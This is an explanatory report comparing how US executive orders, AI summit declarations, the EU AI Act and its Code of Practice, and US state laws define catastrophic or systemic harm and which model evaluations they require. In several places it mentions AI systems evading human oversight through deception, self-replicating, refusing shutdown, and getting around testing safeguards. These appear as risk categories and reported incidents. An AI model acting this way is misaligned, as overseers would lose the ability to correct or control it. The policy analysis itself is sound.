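# How official documents define catastrophic and serious harm, and what those definitions require AI companies to test

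## How does a definition of harm decide what gets tested?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have published documents that describe the worst harms AI might cause. They include US executive orders, commitments from an international summit, the European Union's AI Act, laws in three US states, and safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they assess and limit severe risks from their own models. California's legislature defined harm by the number of deaths and the dollar amount of damage, while EU lawmakers referred to a "significant impact" without giving a number. Most companies list dangerous abilities instead. Developers use these definitions to choose which tests to run before a release, so two definitions that look similar can lead a company to learn quite different things about its model.

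### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Researchers often define these models by ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, uses a definition that covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Lawmakers have mostly preferred a measurable threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. California, New York and Illinois set it at 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of their laws in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to presume that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission lists the EU threshold as under review.

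Such counts are simple to apply, but they quickly become outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice under the AI Act, had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU's threshold within a few years. The US government took a different approach in a June 2026 executive order. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the order tells federal agencies to build a classified test of cyber skills and use it to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model".

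An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, tendencies, or safeguards. The simplest kind is a set of questions with known answers. In other evaluations, the model carries out a whole task with tools, or specialists try to break its safeguards (red-teaming). A poor score can understate a model's abilities, because the model may have refused to answer or held back. The European Commission chapter therefore requires companies that sign the Code to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a plausible wrongdoer could. It gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

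A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular actor or AI system could cause a particular harm. The EU chapter uses the term "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives another reason for the choice, which is that "threat" suggests someone who threatens, and some AI risks involve no such person.

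A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Companies often express it in terms of uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The choice of those other tools, the baseline, can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, includes frameworks in which OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind compared its models with a world without generative AI. If either company had used the present-day internet as its baseline, including rival chatbots, each new model would have been compared with models only slightly weaker, and a long series of small improvements might never have crossed a threshold.

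### The parts of a harm definition

A harm definition states which harms a document covers and how large they must be. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" using nearly all the parts such a definition can have. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act in full.

Definitions differ first in the kinds of harm they cover. California counts death, serious injury and property loss. The EU's definition also covers fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's wording but does not treat a fall in the value of shares as property loss, so a stock market slump after an AI accident would not count.

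Definitions also differ in their severity threshold, the size of harm above which they apply. California's is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. President Biden's 2023 executive order, as quoted by the think tank CNAS (2023), covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a "serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. The quoted passage sets no minimum size for the harm. Chin's example of a catastrophe is "several million fatalities", tens of thousands of times California's number. Anyone who reads that a company has assessed "catastrophic risk" therefore needs to know which definition it used.

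A definition may also limit which harms can be added together. California's definition covers only harm from "a single incident". If criminals used a model in a thousand separate frauds that cost $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The losses would count only if a court treated the whole series as one incident. Other definitions could set a similar limit by counting only the damage within a time window, such as a year.

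The causal link in a definition determines how much the model must contribute to the harm. Under California's act, the model must "materially contribute", which is a lower bar than causing the harm alone. The act's list of definitions doesn't include "materially", so a company has to judge for itself how much help is enough.

Some definitions also specify how the harm must come about. California's lists three ways: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; a cyberattack or certain crimes that the model commits with "no meaningful human oversight"; and the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. If a human hacker closely directs a model through an attack that kills a hundred people, the attack does not fit the second category, even though the deaths are well over the threshold.

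California's definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose AI models). This exclusion resembles the uplift baseline. It applies to a recipe in a library book but not to one available only from other AI models. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material.

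### From the definition to the test

A definition of harm leads first to a risk category (a named kind of danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattack), then to a threat model, a capability threshold, an evaluation, and finally a decision or a report. The EU chapter sets out all of these steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest articulation to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

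A hypothetical case shows how the steps connect. A company has trained a model unusually good at laboratory biology. Its safety staff need to know whether it might help a novice make a known biological weapon, meaning one that somebody has made before.

Staff cannot work out what to measure from California's figure of 50 people. The route to harm is more useful, because expert-level help with a biological weapon falls under a risk category, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The EU chapter names CBRN as one of four risks that companies which sign the Code must always include, along with cyber offence, loss of control (people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model) and harmful manipulation (using a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour).

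Next the staff write the threat model, in which an attacker with some science training but no laboratory experience must choose an agent, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it. The staff mark where good advice would make the most difference. Chin divides the same scenario into a hazard (a model with CBRN abilities), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Treating the model's abilities as the hazard is a deliberate choice, because the same knowledge serves medical research. Those abilities are also what a developer can test.

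The staff derive a capability threshold from the threat model. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, describes working back from the main paths to severe harm to "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess". One threshold in OpenAI's framework fits the invented case almost exactly. A model meets it if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novices would have had anyway.

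The staff might begin the evaluations with questions on laboratory problems and then run an uplift trial. In such a trial, 60 volunteers without laboratory experience might each write a plan for growing a harmless stand-in organism. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. Expert graders then assess the plans without knowing which group each came from. If 6 of 30 plans pass in the internet group and 15 of 30 pass in the model group, the success rate rises from 20% to 50%, an uplift of 30 percentage points. Anthropic used a similar mix of tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. METR lists them as uplift trials with novices, tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public biology benchmark.

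Last, managers decide whether the results cross the threshold and, if they do, whether to add safeguards or hold the model back. A company that follows the EU chapter may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin. It must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules.

Nobody in this sequence tested for 50 deaths, and nobody could. The outcome depends on people and events outside the model, and no ethical experiment would produce it. Companies test abilities that they take as stand-ins. A rough formula shows how much ground the stand-in leaves uncovered:

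extra chance of a qualifying attack ≈ A × (p₁ − p₀) × s

Here A is the number of people who try, p₀ is the chance that one attempt succeeds without the model, p₁ is the chance with it, and s is the chance that a successful attack harms more than 50 people. Evaluations provide evidence only about the difference between p₁ and p₀, and only for the steps tested. The 30-point difference in the invented trial is for written plans, and a novice with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. A trial can also miss a small increase that matters. If there are ten attempts, the model raises the real success rate by half a percentage point, and a successful attack has an even chance of passing the threshold, then the model adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in California's sense. A trial with 60 volunteers could not detect a half-point rise in the success rate. The EU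 chapter has companies estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it allows a verbal score such as "moderate" in place of a number.

The severity threshold therefore affects testing less than the choice of categories and routes does. If California's legislature had set the threshold at 500 victims instead of 50, the company would probably run the same trial. Raising it to Chin's several million would matter more, because staff could then set aside most chemical weapons and concentrate on agents that spread from person to person. The categories and routes vary between documents. Harmful manipulation, for example, is on the EU's list, but California has no route for it, and METR found it in only some company frameworks. The threshold matters most after a disaster, when officials can count the victims and the company has to decide whether it must file a report.

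### What a document can oblige a company to do

Two documents can share a definition but require different things of a company. The most direct effect a definition can have is a duty to test. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires companies to "perform model evaluation" with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Following the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance, and a company that does not follow it must satisfy the Commission by other means.

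A duty to disclose is weaker than a duty to run specific tests. In California, a large developer (annual revenue above $500 million) that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state's act does not list any tests that the developer must run.

California also requires large developers to describe their own method, including how they set the thresholds at which a model "could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer chooses the thresholds, and the act then requires it to comply with the framework it has published. New York has the same arrangement, and its attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Under both laws, a developer that promises an uplift trial has to run one, but it can limit its obligations by promising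 less. Illinois will add a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first such mandate in the country.

Finally, a document may require nothing of companies. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order does not establish formal licensing. In September 2026 the White House issued another order and an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Voluntary documents can still lead to legal requirements. At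 a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the legislatures of California and New York later cited the industry's voluntary frameworks when they made such documents compulsory.

The table shows the situation as of December 2026. Its California dates come from the law firm Goodwin (2025), and its start dates for the EU rules come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

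| Type of document | Examples and dates | Legal force for companies |
|---|---|---|
| US executive orders | Order 14110, October 2023; Order 14409, June 2026; a further order, September 2026 | Order 14110 has had none since its repeal in January 2025; the model-access scheme in Order 14409 is voluntary |
| Summit commitments | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Binding; requires tests |
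| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary; one way to comply with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect from 1 January 2026 | Binding; requires disclosure and a description of the company's method |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 | Same two duties as California, once in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
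| Company safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Voluntary in origin; binding on large developers where state law requires them to comply with their own framework |

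## Which harms did US executive orders and AI summit declarations name?

The White House and the governments that meet at AI summits began to define the worst harms from AI in late 2023, before the US states did. They mostly listed dangerous abilities and did not define harm by the number of victims. The White House named three dangers in 2023 but only one in its order of June 2026. Summit declarations stopped naming severe dangers in 2025 and resumed in late 2026.

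### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order has no separate definition of catastrophic harm. Its drafters instead described a kind of AI model, the "dual-use foundation model", partly by the harm it could do. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the model had to have broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). It also had to show, or be easy to alter so that it showed, "high levels of performance at tasks" posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The order gave three examples of how a model might do so:

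- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The words "such as by" introduce the examples, so other dangers could also have qualified. Each example is fairly narrow. The first concerns non-experts, so it does not describe a model that helps only trained weapons scientists. The third concerns deception, so a model that openly ignored an instruction to stop would fit it poorly. The order does not specify whether "substantially" means compared with a search engine, a textbook or another model.

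The order's definition applied to what a model could do without its safeguards, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not exempt it. The clause on easy modification also covered abilities that a user might add with a little extra training. To find out whether a model qualified, a company would therefore have needed to test it with its refusals switched off, and ideally after some further training on dangerous material.

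The order's opening section mentions other harms, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation and the displacement of workers. These are not among the three examples, and the order covers them elsewhere. Most later texts similarly separate widespread social harms from a short list of security dangers.

A company cannot know whether a model meets a definition of this kind until it has tested the model, so the order temporarily used the amount of training computation to decide which models had to be reported. It directed the secretary of commerce to require reports from companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. Until the secretary set technical conditions, that meant any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20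 operations a second had to report those as well. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

Companies had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected training from attack, as well as who held each model's weights (its learned parameters) and how the holders secured them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, for which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance. Until it did, the Federal Register text required companies to report the results of any testing they had done on four subjects: help with biological weapons for non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", and the model's potential to replicate or spread itself.

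Unlike the definition, this interim list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it includes self-replication instead of deception. It therefore did not expressly require a company to report test results showing that its model could help someone make a nerve agent. The duty also covered only "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

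Federal agencies had their own, broader testing duties. The secretary of energy had to develop tools to evaluate whether models could produce outputs that amount to nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. NIST had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

### Federal priorities since January 2025

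President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Companies no longer had to send the government their training plans or red-team results, and the definition of a dual-use foundation model no longer had legal force. The 10^26 figure remains in the state laws.

The Trump administration kept weapons and cyberattacks as priorities and gave less attention to loss of control. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The department also told CAISI to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and covert influence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly called for evaluating frontier models for national security risks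 such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Neither list includes models that evade human control, the third example in Biden's order, although the plan did recommend research on how to control AI systems.

In December 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (Federal Register, 2025), which concerns a national policy framework for AI. The order opens with the statement that American leadership in AI contributes to national and economic security.

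His next major order on frontier models, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and addresses only cyber dangers. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop the classified cyber test that determines which models are "covered frontier models". The NSA's director sets the threshold. The order doesn't define the term in any other way, such as by a number of computing operations or a size of harm. It doesn't mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control. A developer guided only by this order would have a reason to test a model's hacking skills but not to run an uplift trial in biology.

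The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that developers may be less certain which models the term covers, because the government will define it through classified benchmarks. A published test of hacking skills could help attackers choose a model, and developers could train their models to pass it. But classifying the benchmarks prevents outsiders from comparing the government's threshold with a state law's or a company's threshold.

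Biden required companies to give the government the results of their own tests, while Trump's order lets developers offer a model to the government for officials to assess. Agencies then share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate". The developer can give access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the White House had postponed the signing by about two weeks.

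### The wording of the summit declarations

Summit declarations do not bind companies, but they show which dangers governments could agree on. The first came from a meeting at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the same week as Biden's order. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation, and also recognised "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

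These subjects are broad (biotechnology covers far more than weapons), and the declaration does not explain how serious harm differs from catastrophic harm. The governments gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met partly through evaluations, but did not list any. They also accepted that countries might classify risks differently depending on national circumstances.

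Governments came closer to a definition at Seoul in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), on the Australian government's site, includes a general declaration that leaders of ten countries and the EU signed on 21 May, and a more specific statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the next day. The ministers gave two examples of "severe" risks. A model could pose such a risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. It could also pose one if it was able or inclined "to evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception", or if it could copy and adapt itself without permission.

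The Seoul wording differs from Biden's in small ways that would matter to a tester. Biden's first example is about non-experts, while the ministers were concerned with non-state actors. A terrorist group with trained chemists therefore fits only the Seoul wording, and an inexperienced employee of a government weapons programme fits only Biden's example. The ministers also referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. A capability is something a model can do when asked, whereas a propensity is something it tends to do unasked, so a test for propensity has to give the model a chance to misbehave without suggesting that it should.

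The ministers' examples do not include nuclear weapons, radiological weapons, or cyberattacks, the last of which both Biden and the Bletchley governments had named. China had joined the Bletchley declaration and attended the ministers' meeting at Seoul, but it did not join the agreements there, according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service.

The ministers regarded their examples as a starting point. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

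The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the February AI Action Summit in France, sets no threshold for harm. In it, participants praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments that had come from them, and promised to keep addressing only one risk, "the risks of AI to information integrity". Much of the rest is about access to AI, energy use and jobs. The news site Transformer published a draft before the summit, and its article *Leaked* quoted experts who called the draft a "wasted opportunity". Business Standard reported that the United States declined to sign the final statement, as did the United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit.

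The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 drew far more signatures. The text published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Its section on secure and trusted AI refers only to "potential security aspects", and it endorses "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States signed even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in the Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Companies made separate promises in New Delhi, the first of which concerned evidence on how people use AI in practice, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

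The United States and China have both signed only two of these declarations, Bletchley's in 2023 and New Delhi's. New Delhi's names no severe danger, so Bletchley's list of dangers is still the most specific one that both countries have agreed to.

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the idea of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Earlier declarations had dealt mainly with risks that might arise, but these leaders cited incidents that had already occurred, including AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*).

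On 9 November, nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed a new declaration in Paris. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It gives priority to "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and to risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The declaration covers the same three subjects as Biden's examples but does not emphasise non-experts or deception. Like his order, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Neither the United States nor China signed.

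In Paris, developers also acknowledged the danger that users might remove a model's safeguards. They promised to build in ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Two weeks later, on 23 November, a UN special summit on AI safety met in Bridgetown, Barbados. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that, according to the Finnish transport ministry, the summit's main message was about human-centric, well-governed development and sharing the benefits more evenly.

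The table shows which dangers each text names as severe or priority risks. A text marked "No" for a danger may still mention the subject.

| Text | Chemical or biological weapons | Nuclear or radiological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Disinformation or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 definition, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through deception | No |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | "Biotechnology" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
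| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only as a way to evade oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | No | No | "Information integrity" |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

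### Why companies set their own thresholds after Seoul

The company commitments from Seoul have had more practical effect than any of the declarations, although they name no dangers. Sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers finished their statement. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also promised to check how close its models came to those thresholds and explain how it would keep them below. In the extreme case, if no safeguard could do that, the company would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

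The commitments do not define "severe" or "intolerable", so each company decides what they mean, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The company must explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. A note allows a company to base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, where people will use the model, or other factors, but "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

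Two companies could meet all of this and still treat the same model differently. Suppose the first calls the risk intolerable when its model gives a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon. The second calls it intolerable when it estimates the yearly chance of its model leading to more than 1,000 deaths at more than 1 in 10,000. Each trains a model that gives novices such help and estimates the yearly chance of a disaster that large at 1 in 50,000. The first company has to add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can release its model as it is.

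The main argument for this freedom is that in 2024 there was no agreed way to measure the risks. The companies referred to "the evolving state of the science in this area", and the ministers acknowledged the next day that they needed more empirical data. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes computing power as at best an initial filter, because better algorithms may let a developer build a high-risk system with less of it. A limit on the risk itself would be closer to what the public cares about, but it would require estimates of likelihood and severity that model tests alone cannot provide.

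The freedom to set their own thresholds probably also made it easier for companies in very different positions to sign, since they didn't all have to accept the same number. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed the participation of France's Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and a Chinese company.

But the post's author also saw a weakness in the commitments, which don't settle where a framework's thresholds should be or whether its safeguards are sufficient. The quality of a framework depends on both. The author called these points "absolutely crucial" but thought they were hard to evaluate or make commitments about. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, welcomed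 the commitments but thought they needed to be accompanied by formal regulation.

Later evidence supports the critics. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks and found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Such thresholds barely meet the one condition in the Seoul note, because people can disagree indefinitely about whether a risk has become "severe". The paper also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific. It said that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat from the commitment. The companies had promised at Seoul to give those reasons publicly.

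The lack of agreed science was a good reason not to set a numerical threshold in 2024, but a weaker reason not to name the dangers, since ministers named two a day later. Companies could have promised to assess at least those two without agreeing on when either becomes intolerable. In practice, most did arrive at a rough common list. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies concentrate on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyberattack, and that most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified.

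Companies that had not already published a framework were to do so before the French summit in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that more organisations had joined by then. A December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 20 signatories, 12 of which had published a framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework.

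In November 2026 the signatories in Paris promised to develop "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", which had been missing at Seoul, and to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format. The declaration gives no date for the framework. Five of the original Seoul companies signed: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs list of signatories.

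## What is a systemic risk under the EU AI Act, and what must providers evaluate?

The EU's AI Act requires providers to test their most capable models for "systemic risk". Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. "Systemic risk" covers more kinds of harm than the US orders and most summit declarations named. The dangers to test for are listed in the voluntary Code of Practice, not in the Act. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess and requires signatories to search for others.

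### The definition in Article 3(65)

Under the Act's definition, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces as adopted, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models of this type. The definition therefore excludes dangers that much weaker models also pose. Spam email is excluded, for example, because almost any chatbot can write it. But if only the best few models can find unknown flaws in banking software, the resulting danger is specific to them.

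Under this definition, the level that counts as high-impact rises as the best models improve. On a literal reading, help with a biological weapon could stop being a systemic risk once ordinary models can give the same help, even though more people could then get that help. The Code partly avoids this by having signatories always assess the risk from biological weapons.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This wording fits the Act's purpose, which begins with improving the EU's internal market. The impact can come from the models' "reach" (how widely people and businesses use them). It can also come from harm that has happened or that a provider could reasonably foresee, whether to fundamental rights, safety, public security, public health or "the society as a whole".

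The EU AI Act's definition covers harms to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, even when nobody is physically injured. California's definition would not count those harms, no matter how many people they affected.

Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model and the people who use those products. If a model tends to write insecure code, hundreds of products built on it may have the same weakness. A long series of separate frauds might therefore count as a systemic risk in the EU if an ability found only in the best models made the frauds possible. California's "single incident" rule would probably exclude such a series.

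The definition contains no number of deaths or euros, and the Act does not define "significant". The Act separately defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so an unlikely catastrophe and a likelier, milder harm could both qualify. Without a numerical threshold, a company cannot dismiss a danger because the deaths it expects fall just below a cutoff, but two companies can disagree about whether the same harm is significant.

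### Which models the rules cover

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the US state laws. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the rules still apply to the model.

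The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This power matters because better algorithms might let a company match the leading models with far less computation. According to AGORA's text of the Act, the Commission must consider the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and its number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

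According to one of the Act's introductory recitals, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that the 10^25 threshold would remain a strong predictor. In a statement published with the chapter, they asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and using measures of capability as well as computation. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, although Parliament or the governments of the member states can object.

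### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

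The Act requires a provider to document its evaluation strategy, including the criteria, measurements, results and known limitations, and to show this to the AI Office on request, but the article doesn't specify any danger, required test or pass mark. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download does not remove these duties, although it exempts less capable models from some of the Act's paperwork. The second duty covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling and using it, which fits awkwardly with the Act's exemption for research and testing before release.

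Companies may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (an official technical standard for the purpose). Article 55 gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company complies with the Act, only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, although CSET (2025) described the Code as giving it too. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory gets a ready-made method and a good idea of what the regulator expects, but the Commission could still find it in breach of the Act.

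### How signatories choose which risks to assess

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, dated July 2025, turns Article 55 into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must take the steps below, apart from some exemptions. Where the chapter lists example methods, the company can usually choose among them.

A signatory must always assess four risks, which the European Commission chapter calls "specified systemic risks":

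- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve.
- **Loss of control:** people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, self-replication, deception and a model's autonomous work on improving AI.
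- **Cyber offence:** enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example by automating the discovery of software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** helping someone to distort people's behaviour or beliefs strategically, through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. The targets may be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

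These descriptions are broader than those in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The CBRN risk includes models that might help trained scientists carry out a deadlier attack, as well as models that might help non-experts. It also covers accidents, so a company has to consider a well-meaning researcher who follows a model's bad advice. The loss-of-control risk does not depend on deception, so a model that openly refused to shut down would count.

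The signatory must then look for further systemic risks. It begins by listing risks to the five interests in the Act's definition, drawing on the chapter's examples. These include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health or the environment, threats to democratic processes, and concentration of power. It must also consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office.

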